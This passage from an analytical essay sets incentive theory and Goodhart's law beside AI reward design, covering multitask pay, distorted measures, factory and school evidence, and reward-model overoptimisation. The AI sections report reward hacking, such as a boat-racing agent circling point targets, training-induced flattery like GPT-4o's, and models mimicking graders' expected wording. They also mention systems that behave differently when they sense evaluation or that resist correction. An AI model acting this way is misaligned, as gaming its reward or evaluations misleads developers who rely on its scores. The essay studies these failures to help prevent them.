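Overlooking the competition between tasks can leave a school worse off than if it had paid a flat salary. If C₁₂ is really 0.4 but the school assumes no interaction and so pays 0.67, it loses about 0.22 units of value compared with a flat salary, taking the B and C terms as constant. The best reward, 0.14, would have gained it only 0.017 units, about a thirteenth of that loss.

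### When the right reward is zero

The best reward reaches zero at the same point in both columns. A more precise test of basic skills removes the cost of risk from the denominator but doesn't change the numerator, which determines whether any reward is worth paying. The school would do better to look for a way to measure higher-order thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's general result, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it become harder to measure.

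Beyond 0.5, the formula gives a negative reward, which means paying teachers for lower scores. Teachers could easily lower scores without teaching anyone to think. If agents can lower the measure without effort, the best practical reward is zero throughout that range, even for a desirable task that the principal can measure perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a starker result about home remodelling, where contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive. In their model, a contractor divides working hours between punctuality, which is measurable, and things like courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which are not. The contractor is content to work a certain number of hours for the agreed price and doesn't mind how those hours are divided. A job done with no care at all is worthless to the homeowner.

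The proof compares three contracts. Under a fixed price, the contractor doesn't mind how hours are divided between care and speed and will follow the homeowner's wishes, so the job is valuable. Under a bonus for punctuality, however small, the contractor earns more for every hour moved from care to speed without working any harder, so all the hours go to speed and the job is worthless. Under a penalty for punctuality, the contractor ignores the schedule and works fewer hours in total, which is also worse than the fixed price.

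A real contractor probably wouldn't abandon all care for a tiny bonus. The sudden collapse comes from assuming that hours are perfectly interchangeable, and the fixed price works only if the contractor is willing to do some good work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that commercial construction contracts often reward punctuality, and they suggest that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which voids any deadline.

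The result reverses when effort on one task makes the other easier. A teacher who gets pupils reading fluently may find it easier to teach them to argue about what they have read. In the first row of the table, the best reward for basic skills is 1.27, more than the 1 they are worth by themselves, because rewarding them also increases the untested work. The sign of C₁₂ depends on whether work on one task makes the other easier or harder for the teacher. Two kinds of learning may be most valuable to a pupil in combination and still compete for the teacher's time.

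### Noise and distortion

The teacher model assumes that test scores rise only when teachers put real effort into basic skills. Many measures also rise for worse reasons, such as fraud. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that Holmstrom gave the example of Wells Fargo, which paid staff for the number of accounts they opened. Some staff created fake accounts. The bank could already count accounts exactly, so a more precise measure would not have helped.

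The economist George Baker studied performance measures in 1992, and his 2002 paper *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* describes them by two separate properties, risk and distortion. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions an agent can take to raise the measure and those that would raise the value the principal cares about.

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, set out the formula. Let f list how much each of the agent's possible actions adds to value, and let g list how much each adds to the measure. If f and g are drawn as arrows with an angle θ between them, the best reward per unit of the measure is

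b = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the two arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1 and there is no distortion. In this model, where the cost of each action rises with the square of the effort, the best reward achieves the following share of the gain that would be possible if the principal could direct the agent's effort perfectly:

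share = cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

In the earlier teacher example, the two tasks are worth 1 and 2 per unit of effort, and here we assume they don't compete. A test that responds only to the first task has a cos²θ of 0.2, so rewarding test results achieves only 20% of the possible gain, even if the test is perfectly precise. Rewarding an inspector's rating that responds to both tasks in the right proportions achieves 50%, even if the rating is so noisy that rσ² equals |g|². The rating is a better basis for pay than the perfectly precise test as long as rσ² is less than 4|g|².

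A distorted measure may still provide useful information. Kaarbøe and Olsen discuss a school system that gives standardised tests but doesn't pay teachers by the results, because doing so would encourage teaching to the test. They add that removing the bonus doesn't remove the incentive entirely, since good scores may make a teacher look talented and lead to a later raise or a choice of classes. The company's engineers could also favour the benchmark without a bonus if managers notice who improved it.

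### Evidence from factories and schools

A good test of the theory has to measure quality that workers believe nobody is checking. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) did this at five factories in Fujian, China. The 126 workers packed or assembled products such as clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected at most 5% of the goods, and didn't record who had made those. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and traced it to its maker.

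After a baseline period, each worker spent about a day earning a bonus for output above a target, and about a day with only a letter of encouragement. Half had the bonus first. The bonuses came to roughly 40% of base pay. Output rose 25.6% above the baseline with the bonus and 9.4% with the letter, so the bonus added about 16 percentage points.

Defects also rose. The researchers' main estimate is that the defect rate was 72% higher with the bonus than with the letter. They used the logarithm of the defect rate, which needed an adjustment because about a quarter of the hourly rates were zero. The simple averages show a smaller gap, with defect rates of 0.9% in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. Output net of defects still increased, so whether the bonus was a mistake depends on what a defect costs, and a faulty burglar alarm could easily cost more than several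 good ones earn.

Nearly all the loss of quality occurred among workers on flat hourly wages. Their output rose 29% and their defect rate 97%, compared with the letter. Among workers who already earned piece rates (pay for each item), output rose only 3.7% and defects didn't change significantly. In the version they published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also find a significant loss of quality only among the flat-rate workers. The researchers suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. If so, the lack of harm from an additional reward is poor evidence that the original piece rate was harmless. But the factories had chosen their own pay schemes, so other differences between them may have contributed to these results.

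Many other studies have found little or no diversion of effort. According to Hong and colleagues, experiments with performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India improved the rewarded results without harming others. When the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees to submit reports by a deadline, they became much faster and their recommendations to the editor were as good as before, though their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter. In an earlier experiment at one of the same Chinese factories, a bonus for quantity did not lower quality on tasks where managers could observe quality.

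Hong and colleagues think much of the difference arises because people keep up unrewarded work if their employer can see it. This explanation fits the results, but it rests mainly on comparisons between studies. They recommend that employers who can't pay for every aspect of a job at least try to observe the aspects they don't pay for. A rough measure of an important good may therefore help protect that good, even when the measure is too noisy to use in a pay formula.

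Responding to a bad measure doesn't always do much harm. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, studied an American job-training programme that judged its centres by short-run results. These were only weakly related to the training's long-run effects, and sometimes inversely. The centres responded to the standards, but cream skimming (favouring applicants who would make the figures look good) caused only small gains or losses in efficiency.

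The more of good teaching that test scores miss, the more a school puts at risk by rewarding the scores. In *What Do Test Scores Miss?*, Jackson (2016) used records of 573,963 ninth-grade pupils in North Carolina to estimate teachers' effects on test scores and on behaviour. The measure of behaviour combined grades, absences, suspensions and whether pupils moved up to tenth grade on time. The correlation between teachers' effects on scores and on behaviour was only 0.22.

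When both effects were analysed together, a teacher one standard deviation better at raising scores increased pupils' chance of graduating from high school by 0.12 percentage points, compared with 1.47 points for a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour. Jackson's published version (2018) also finds that effects on behaviour predict larger effects on graduation. *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, which links the same state's school records to arrests, found no relation between teachers' effects on scores and pupils' later arrests, though effects on scores were associated with college attendance. Teachers who reduced suspensions and improved attendance also reduced arrests.

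Jackson did not compare teachers under different rewards, so these findings don't prove that testing drew effort away from improving pupils' behaviour. They do suggest that a school paying for scores alone would reward only a small part of what teachers do for their pupils. But Jackson advises against using the behaviour measure to hold teachers accountable, because they can manipulate parts of it, for instance by giving higher grades without teaching any better. The measure predicts graduation well partly because nobody had a strong reason to inflate it.

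### Other ways to protect the unmeasured task

A principal can sometimes separate the tasks instead of weakening the reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the easily measured tasks should go to one person and the rest to another, and that only the first person should have strong rewards. A school could have one teacher drill basic skills and another lead discussions. The company could pay its benchmark team by results and its honesty team a fixed salary, though both teams would still be changing the same model.

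When the tasks cannot be separated, the principal can choose the agent carefully. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) consider a manager who divides resources between two goods, one of them badly measured. They show that the principal may do best to appoint someone who cares more about the badly measured good than the principal does. The manager's bias offsets the pull of the reward, so the principal can strongly reward the better-measured good. In *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026) reach a similar conclusion about managers biased towards societal impact in companies that also want profits. In practice, it is hard to find out what candidates care about.

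A principal can also use the measure without tying pay to it by a fixed formula. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, describe agreements in which the weight on a formal measure depends on circumstances that both sides can see but no auditor could verify. A head teacher could discount a jump in scores after watching a month of lessons devoted to practice tests. This works only if the teachers trust the head's judgement.

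### Training an AI system

Developers don't have to compensate a language model in training for tiring work or an uncertain income, so the economic model's terms for effort and risk lose their original meaning. But developers do have limited data, computing power and attention. Engineers who spend the week on benchmark failures have less time to read conversations for signs of dishonesty. The economic model applies directly to these engineers, who are paid wages.

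Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function used in training to a contract. A complete contract would set out what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. People can rarely write one, because they fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too costly to spell out, and can't verify still others in court. Reward designers have similar difficulties. A system OpenAI trained to earn points in a boat-racing game learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

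Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that an AI system gets only the reward its designer wrote down. This is their reply to the objection that an employee arrives with interests of their own, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. When the written reward differs from what the designer wanted, training can favour behaviour that scores well but serves the designer badly. This can happen even in a system far too simple to plan any deception.

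Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the economists' model more formally. They replace wages and the cost of effort with a fixed budget of resources, such as computation, divided among several qualities, only some of which are evaluated. A parameter λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation rather than the designer's real aims. They prove that the unevaluated qualities get no more than their ideal share of the budget, and usually less.

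The size of the loss depends heavily on λ. Suppose programming and honesty are the only two qualities, honesty matters twice as much, and each quality equals the square root of the resources it gets. The best split gives programming 20% of the budget and honesty 80%. If the evaluation covers only programming and weights it correctly, a λ of 0.5 splits the budget evenly and loses about 5% of the total value. With a λ of 0.9, honesty gets only 4% of the budget and the loss is about 39%.

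Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities will get too much or too little. They say a quality in the evaluation gets too little whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, but this is not always true. With λ at 0.5, cutting the reward weight on programming from 1 to 0.9 still leaves it with 47% of the budget instead of 20%, because it receives some of the resources taken from honesty.

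A more serious limitation is that the model includes the harm rewards do but not their benefits. The system always uses its whole fixed budget, so removing the reward would restore the ideal split. In real training, rewards can also make a system more capable overall. A developer therefore can't use the model to work out how strongly to reward programming, in the way a school can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula to set its rewards.

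The fixed budget also rules out cases where improving one quality improves another. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems (2026)* draws a parallel between the way an AI system's outputs constrain one another and economists' distinction between tasks that compete and tasks that help each other. Practice at checking code, for example, might make a model better at noticing its own false statements. Developers can test this by training on one quality and measuring the other. If the second improves, the argument for a weak reward no longer applies to that pair.

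Baker's account of distortion needs fewer changes, because it doesn't depend on scarce effort or a dislike of risk. Wang and Huang give the example of human raters who can't tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. Training on their ratings will tend to produce flattery, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025. Adding raters or computing power wouldn't help, because the raters all make the same mistake and the pleasing answer would still get the higher rating.

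Choosing an agent who already cares about the unmeasured good also has a rough counterpart in training. A developer might try to lower λ by training a model to value honesty before rewarding it for programming. In the example with two qualities, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the loss from 39% to 5%, even if the evaluation stays the same. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation, but this will mislead the developer if the system can tell that someone is still watching.

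## How hard to push on a measure before it stops helping

Rewards can draw people's effort away from unmeasured work, but a measure can also fail when nobody is rewarded for raising it. If a company trains a model to raise its programming score, the model may improve in most respects for a while and then start to get worse, so the company would like to know when to stop training.

### What happens to the parts a proxy leaves out

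Neth gives a small example. Suppose value has two parts, x and y, such as happiness and beauty, and total value is x + y. Neither part can fall below 0, and limited resources constrain them jointly:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of x takes twice as many resources as the one before it, and the same goes for y. The best state those resources allow has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If people can measure only x, and so maximise x alone, they end up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25.

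If they start with x and y both at 3, the total is 6. Some resources are unused, so x can first rise to about 3.58 without lowering y, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, raising x lowers y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and the total is back to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a unit takes y from 2 to 0, leaving a total of about 4.25. People who start with x and y both at 2, for a total of 4, still gain slightly from the whole process.

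Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result that includes the collapse of y. In their model, value depends on many features of the world and the proxy depends on only some of them. More of any feature is better but uses up resources, and each feature has a lowest possible value. If someone maximises the proxy completely and the process settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends up at its minimum.

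The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while an omitted feature is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because diversity is difficult to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

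Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each. The proxy is the sum of the first two, and total value is the sum of all four. As the system gives up diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, total value rises from 18.8 to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5. It falls back to 18.8 when the proxy reaches 12.8, and to 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum, also 14.1. The last 10% increase in the proxy therefore reduces total value by a quarter.

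The theorem also applies when the measure is only a sign of the good. If people care only about x but maximise y because the two have usually gone together, and x and y compete for resources, x ends up at its minimum.

### When full optimisation does harm

Driving the omitted features to their minimum may do little damage if they matter little or can't fall far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore looked for a condition that guarantees harm. Neth calls their condition Compactness. For any level of value, the states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set when the features' minimums are ignored. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or produce a very bad state.

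They proved that under this condition, fully optimising any incomplete proxy pushes value below any given level if an omitted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, if y could fall to −10, maximising x would leave a total of about −5.7.

Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the guarantee depends on how far the omitted features can fall. In the actual example y stops at 0, so people who start at (2, 2) end up better off even though Compactness holds. The condition is also too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point. Converting x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't change which states are better than others, and maximising x would do the same damage as before, but Compactness would no longer hold.

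Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every affordable state with the highest possible value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

Fully optimising the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leaves people worse off than doing nothing if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no feasible state without y is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Minimal Balance requires only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking, so neither requires anyone to put a number on value.

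The company can roughly check Actual Balance by imagining a model with the highest achievable programming score and no honesty. If that model would be worse than the present one, pushing the score to its maximum must eventually do harm. But neither condition shows how soon the harm begins, because the theorem describes only the end point of optimisation.

Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Both subtract the value of the state that maximises the proxy, which is 4.25 in the example, from the value of another state. Ideal proxy loss subtracts it from the value of the best feasible state, 6.64, which gives about 2.4. Actual proxy loss subtracts it from the value of the present state, which gives 1.75 for people who start at (3, 3) and −0.25 for those who start at (2, 2).

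Ideal proxy loss is also the most that anyone should give up to measure and maximise true value instead of the proxy. People starting at (2, 2) would gain a quarter of a unit from maximising the proxy, but they could sensibly give up as much as 2.4 units to maximise true value instead.

### How easily the parts come apart

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the optimiser can trade any feature for any other. In practice an optimiser chooses actions, and most actions change many features together. A school that gets more pupils to attend will probably raise both their test scores and their curiosity. If every available way of raising the proxy also raises the unmeasured good, maximising the proxy does the good no harm. A good becomes harder to neglect as the proxy includes more of the things that usually accompany it.

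This objection is more convincing for weak optimisers than for strong ones. A more capable optimiser can find unusual actions that raise x alone, so a proxy that was accurate enough for one system may not be for its successor. Greater capability may also help people build more accurate proxies, but nobody has shown whether proxies will improve faster than optimisers' ability to find such actions.

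In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model how the harm an agent can do depends on its capability. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results.

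Including every feature in the proxy doesn't guarantee safety either, because the proxy may weigh the features wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated restaurant that cares about both how many meals it serves and how much customers enjoy them. Under some weightings of the two, it would serve as many meals as possible and ignore enjoyment completely. In general, if a bad state is achievable with the available resources and can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another, some proxy that includes every feature still leads to it.

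These results show that such proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues note, not how likely training is to produce one. Moderately wrong weights can be fairly harmless. In Neth's example, a proxy that gives x three times its proper weight relative to y leads to a total of 6.23, close to the best possible 6.64. At ten times the proper weight, the total is 5.05, still better than the 4.25 from leaving y out. Giving a hard-to-measure good even a rough weight can therefore prevent much of the damage, if the good can be measured at all.

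### Selecting on a measure that contains errors

The model so far has no uncertainty. Other work treats the proxy as a measurement with error, M = G + error, and studies how the average G among options with M above a threshold changes as the threshold rises.

When the good and the error both follow normal distributions, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* gives the following result for a high threshold m:

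average G ≈ m × (variance of G + covariance of G and error) / variance of M

If the error is independent of the good and the variance of G is 1, this is m/(1 + k), the same shrinkage as before. The good keeps rising as the threshold rises. But the correlation between M and G among the remaining options falls towards zero, because those options have nearly equal scores and differ mainly in their errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

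The good can fall in the normal case too, but only if its covariance with the errors is negative enough to make the sum in the brackets negative. M and G would then be negatively correlated before any selection, and a chooser with some readings of G could discover this early.

Errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous are more dangerous than normally distributed ones. Suppose the company produces 10,000 variants of a model, and the benchmark score reflects usefulness perfectly except that ten variants exploit a bug that adds ten standard deviations to their scores. Those ten are average in usefulness. The noise ratio k is then about 0.1. The table compares this case with normally distributed errors that have the same k, and gives usefulness in standard deviations above the average variant.

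| Variants kept | Average usefulness, ordinary errors | Correlation of score and usefulness among those kept, ordinary errors | Average usefulness, rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.67 | 0.79 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.54 | 0.70 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.21 | 0.64 | 0 |

Across all variants, the correlation between score and usefulness is 0.95 in both cases, and the results are also similar for selection as strict as the top 1%. But the top 0.1% consists entirely of variants that exploit the bug, and these are on average no more useful than variants picked at random. Reliability is enough to work out how much weight a reading deserves in an ordinary comparison, but not how hard anyone can safely select on it.

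*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several cases in which the error is independent of the good. If the good lies between 0 and 1 and errors become exponentially rarer with size, the average good rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. If errors instead follow a power law, large ones are much more common, and the average good rises, falls, and eventually returns to what it would have been with no selection. If the good itself follows a power law, and extreme values of it are more common than extreme errors, very high scores mostly reflect the good, and the measure M remains an excellent guide.

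El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If the correlation between the measure and the good is 0.9, a chooser should keep at least about the top half of the options. At 0.99, the chooser should keep at least the top 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is too strict because their calculation assumes the good has a variance of 1, while a good spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With the variance corrected, and assuming a correlation of 0.99 and the power law from their graphs, the average good peaks at about 0.97 when the chooser keeps the top 3% of options. It falls to 0.83 at the top 0.1% and to 0.57 at the top one in 100,000, compared with an average of 0.5 across all options. Even a correlation of 0.99 therefore doesn't make extreme selection worthwhile.

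Selecting hard on a measure can produce less of the good than choosing at random would, if worse options tend to have larger errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the good falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which it falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the good. This happens because very large errors are more common among the worst options. Checking that a measure is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad options would not reveal this danger.

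El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommender whose users partly come to prefer whatever it shows them. The measure of satisfaction underestimates how strongly this happens. Across 100,000 settings, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. Yet the setting with the highest measure gives a real satisfaction of 986, less than 2% of the 56,539 that the best setting gives. They regard this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems.

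A precise proxy is therefore safe to maximise when very large errors are rarer than very large values of the good, and when bad options are not especially prone to such errors. A high correlation between the proxy and the good among ordinary options doesn't show that either condition holds. The company would learn more by finding out how its highest scorers got their scores.

A ceiling on the score doesn't remove the problem. No model can solve more than 1,000 of 1,000 tasks, but a model with a perfect score could still be terrible in other ways. If M has a ceiling and the good can fall very far, a large positive error occurs when a very bad option gets a good score.

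### Overoptimisation in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how the damage grows. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that people like. They first train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then use its scores as the proxy. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would be expensive, so the researchers used a separate "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model supplied the preferences for training the proxy, and its scores later showed whether the answers had really improved.

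They measured optimisation pressure by KL divergence, which quantifies how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. The best-of-n method generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is usually taken to be log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers and 8.0 for 8,192. As divergence increased, the gold score at first rose roughly with its square root, then peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

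Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, required more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. Larger language models gave better answers overall but gained less from optimisation, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as those of smaller models. Using a larger model therefore did not protect against a flawed proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The 2022 curves depend on the errors of particular proxies, so a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), goes too far in concluding that they prove Goodhart's law.

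*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. A proxy that is always too high by the same amount ranks every answer correctly, so selecting on it can't systematically lower quality. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward could also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It also mentions a 2026 case where changing a system's instructions raised its score for giving the right reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had started to mimic the expected wording but was no more precise at identifying defects.

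The position of the peak depends on how much evidence went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the true gain from any method that learns from pairwise comparisons between answers:

gain ≤ σ √(2 · min(B, log(1 + 2pD)))

- σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers.
- B is the divergence that the developer allows.
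- D is the number of comparisons.
- p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

There are two limits, one from the amount of pressure (B) and one from the amount of evidence (D). If B is small, the system can't move far from its usual answers. If D is small, most answers have never appeared in a comparison, and all we know about those in this model is that they are average in expectation. D comparisons involve at most 2D answers, so the best possible result is to find the best relevant answer among those.

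The developer should therefore let B grow roughly in line with log(pD), since slower growth wastes some of the evidence and faster growth risks overoptimisation. Extra evidence also has steeply diminishing returns. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises the upper limit on the gain only from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied them to 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score it reached at any level of pressure.

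A curve proportional to √log D, plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. With realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the preferences, it explained about 95% to 96%. For the smallest proxy without noise, a straight line in D explained only 57%, but a curve in log D fit almost exactly as well as one in √log D. The results are good evidence that the peak rises very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The judge was another model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

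In their theory, a proxy can avoid this decline if it equals the average true reward given all the evidence, which makes it a perfectly shrunken estimate. However strong the selection on such an estimate, the true reward doesn't fall short of it on average, so the true reward levels off instead of falling. In the bug example, a score ten standard deviations above average would almost certainly come from the bug, so perfect shrinkage would move the estimate back to about zero. But this requires knowing that such bugs exist and roughly how common they are, and ordinary reward models aren't guaranteed to shrink their estimates this way.

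### Stopping, and the alternatives to stopping

Neth suggests optimising a proxy until true value starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This requires much less knowledge than maximising true value, because the chooser needs to know only whether things are getting better or worse. In the example that starts at (3, 3), someone who stopped as soon as true value began to fall would end with a true value of about 6.58, nearly the best possible.

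Even the direction of change can be hard to see. If each tester's marks for honesty have an error with a standard deviation of one point, and five testers mark each version, the difference between two versions' average marks has a standard error of about 0.63 points. A real fall of half a point could easily go unnoticed. With 32 testers for each version, the standard error would be 0.25 points. Neth adds that harm may appear only after a delay, and that true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

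*Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on AI systems for legal reasoning, proposes two warning signs. One is a fall in the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent stretch of training. The correlation should stay near 1, and it drifts towards 0 or below when the proxy fails. This sign could easily give false alarms, because the proxy may hardly vary over a short stretch, and the correlation can then be low even while the true reward is rising, as in the benign case.

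The other sign is based on total gains since the start of training. The developer uses the first tenth of training to estimate how much the proxy rises for each unit of true reward, then checks whether the proxy's total gain exceeds what that rate predicts. This is a better guide to whether further training is worthwhile, though it assumes that the early relation was sound. Both signs require measurements of the true reward throughout training, and the developer should keep those measurements out of the training so that the model doesn't learn to raise them too.

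*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where optimising a measure stops helping, so developers of general-purpose AI must set a limit on optimisation beforehand. This doesn't follow for most products, because a developer can go slightly past that point, notice the decline and return to an earlier version. The argument is much stronger where going too far could do irreversible harm. Maier and colleagues have in mind systems that resist correction, which a developer can't rely on being able to switch off once things get worse.

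One way to set a limit in advance is to choose at random from the highest-scoring options instead of taking the top one. Cross and colleagues recommend research on systems that do this, which Jessica Taylor named quantilizers in 2016. In the bug example, the top scorer is the most useful of the ten variants that exploit the bug, and its usefulness averages about 1.54. The usefulness of a random choice from the top 1% averages 2.43. A random choice from the top 1% is at most 100 times as likely to have a given fault as a random choice from all the variants, so a fault found in one variant per thousand has at most a 10% chance of being in the chosen one. The chooser doesn't need to measure G for each option, but does need a rough idea of how common serious faults are and how bad they would be.

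Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider holding fixed the features that the proxy omits. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true value, provided the proxy weights its own features correctly. In Neth's example, holding y at 3 allows a total of 6.58, and holding it at 2 allows a total of 6. The chooser doesn't need to know how much y is worth but must be able to tell whether it has changed. This is difficult when the proxy omits many features and nobody has a full list of them.

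They also consider replacing the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement over short distances if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If people change the proxy frequently, hold the other features fixed, and always trade the least valuable feature for the most valuable one, they eventually reach the best possible state.

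As Neth points out, this method requires a great deal of knowledge. People must be able to measure every feature at some stage and judge how much each one matters at the current point. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy. A looser version is more practical. For example, a company that notices its models becoming less candid can add a rough measure of candour to its objective without knowing exactly how much candour matters.

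Using several proxies requires less knowledge of G, but it helps only when the proxies have different faults. Suppose the company has two benchmarks, each with a different bug that one variant in a thousand exploits. If the bugs are independent, only about one variant in a million will exploit both, so requiring high scores on both removes nearly all the false winners. But if both benchmarks test only programming, a dishonest model can pass both, and adding a third programming benchmark won't change that.

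## Getting a better reading of what is hard to measure

If a company learns little from its testers' ratings for honesty, it can pay for better ratings by hiring more testers, giving them more time or changing how they work. Whether it should depends on how much this would cost.

### Whether to pay for a better reading

Neth's limit on what to pay is the ideal proxy loss, the value that people miss by maximising the proxy instead of true value.

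Suppose the company will release one of ten candidate models, and honesty has three times the weight of programming skill. Let one unit of value be one standard deviation of programming skill, or 20 benchmark tasks. Choosing by the benchmark alone gains 1.54 units on average, while choosing with perfect knowledge of both goods gains 4.87. The 3.33-unit difference is worth about 67 tasks, so the company should give up no more than that to find out how honest its models are.

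Real testers have imperfect knowledge, so the company should also estimate how much each one adds. If one tester's marks have a reliability of 0.3, using them alongside the benchmark raises the gain to 2.96 units, which is 1.42 more than the benchmark alone. A second tester adds 0.53 units, a third 0.30, a fourth 0.19 and a fifth 0.13. If each tester costs the equivalent of 0.15 units, the company should hire four. The first tester provides most of the benefit, so a company with a small budget still has good reason to hire one.

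### Splitting the question, comparing and blinding

A model's honesty includes not stating falsehoods, admitting its mistakes and describing its own work accurately. Testers who score these separately can see which ones they disagree about.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a procedure for splitting a vague aim. Designers list their objectives, ask why each one matters until they reach something they want for its own sake, and then look for a measurable sign of it. For a self-driving car, the reason to "drive smoothly" is to spare passengers discomfort, and the sign is how satisfied they say they are. If an objective has no measurable sign, Shi and Knox advise splitting it further. If a system could game one sign, they advise using several, chosen so that gaming all of them at once would require roughly the behaviour people wanted. The signs still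 need checking. Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration or jerk as a sign of how well a car avoids collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid hitting a cyclist scores badly on both.

Researchers can also use data to identify the parts of a hard-to-measure good. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the full score on several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. However, using fewer questions can't make the existing tests more valid.

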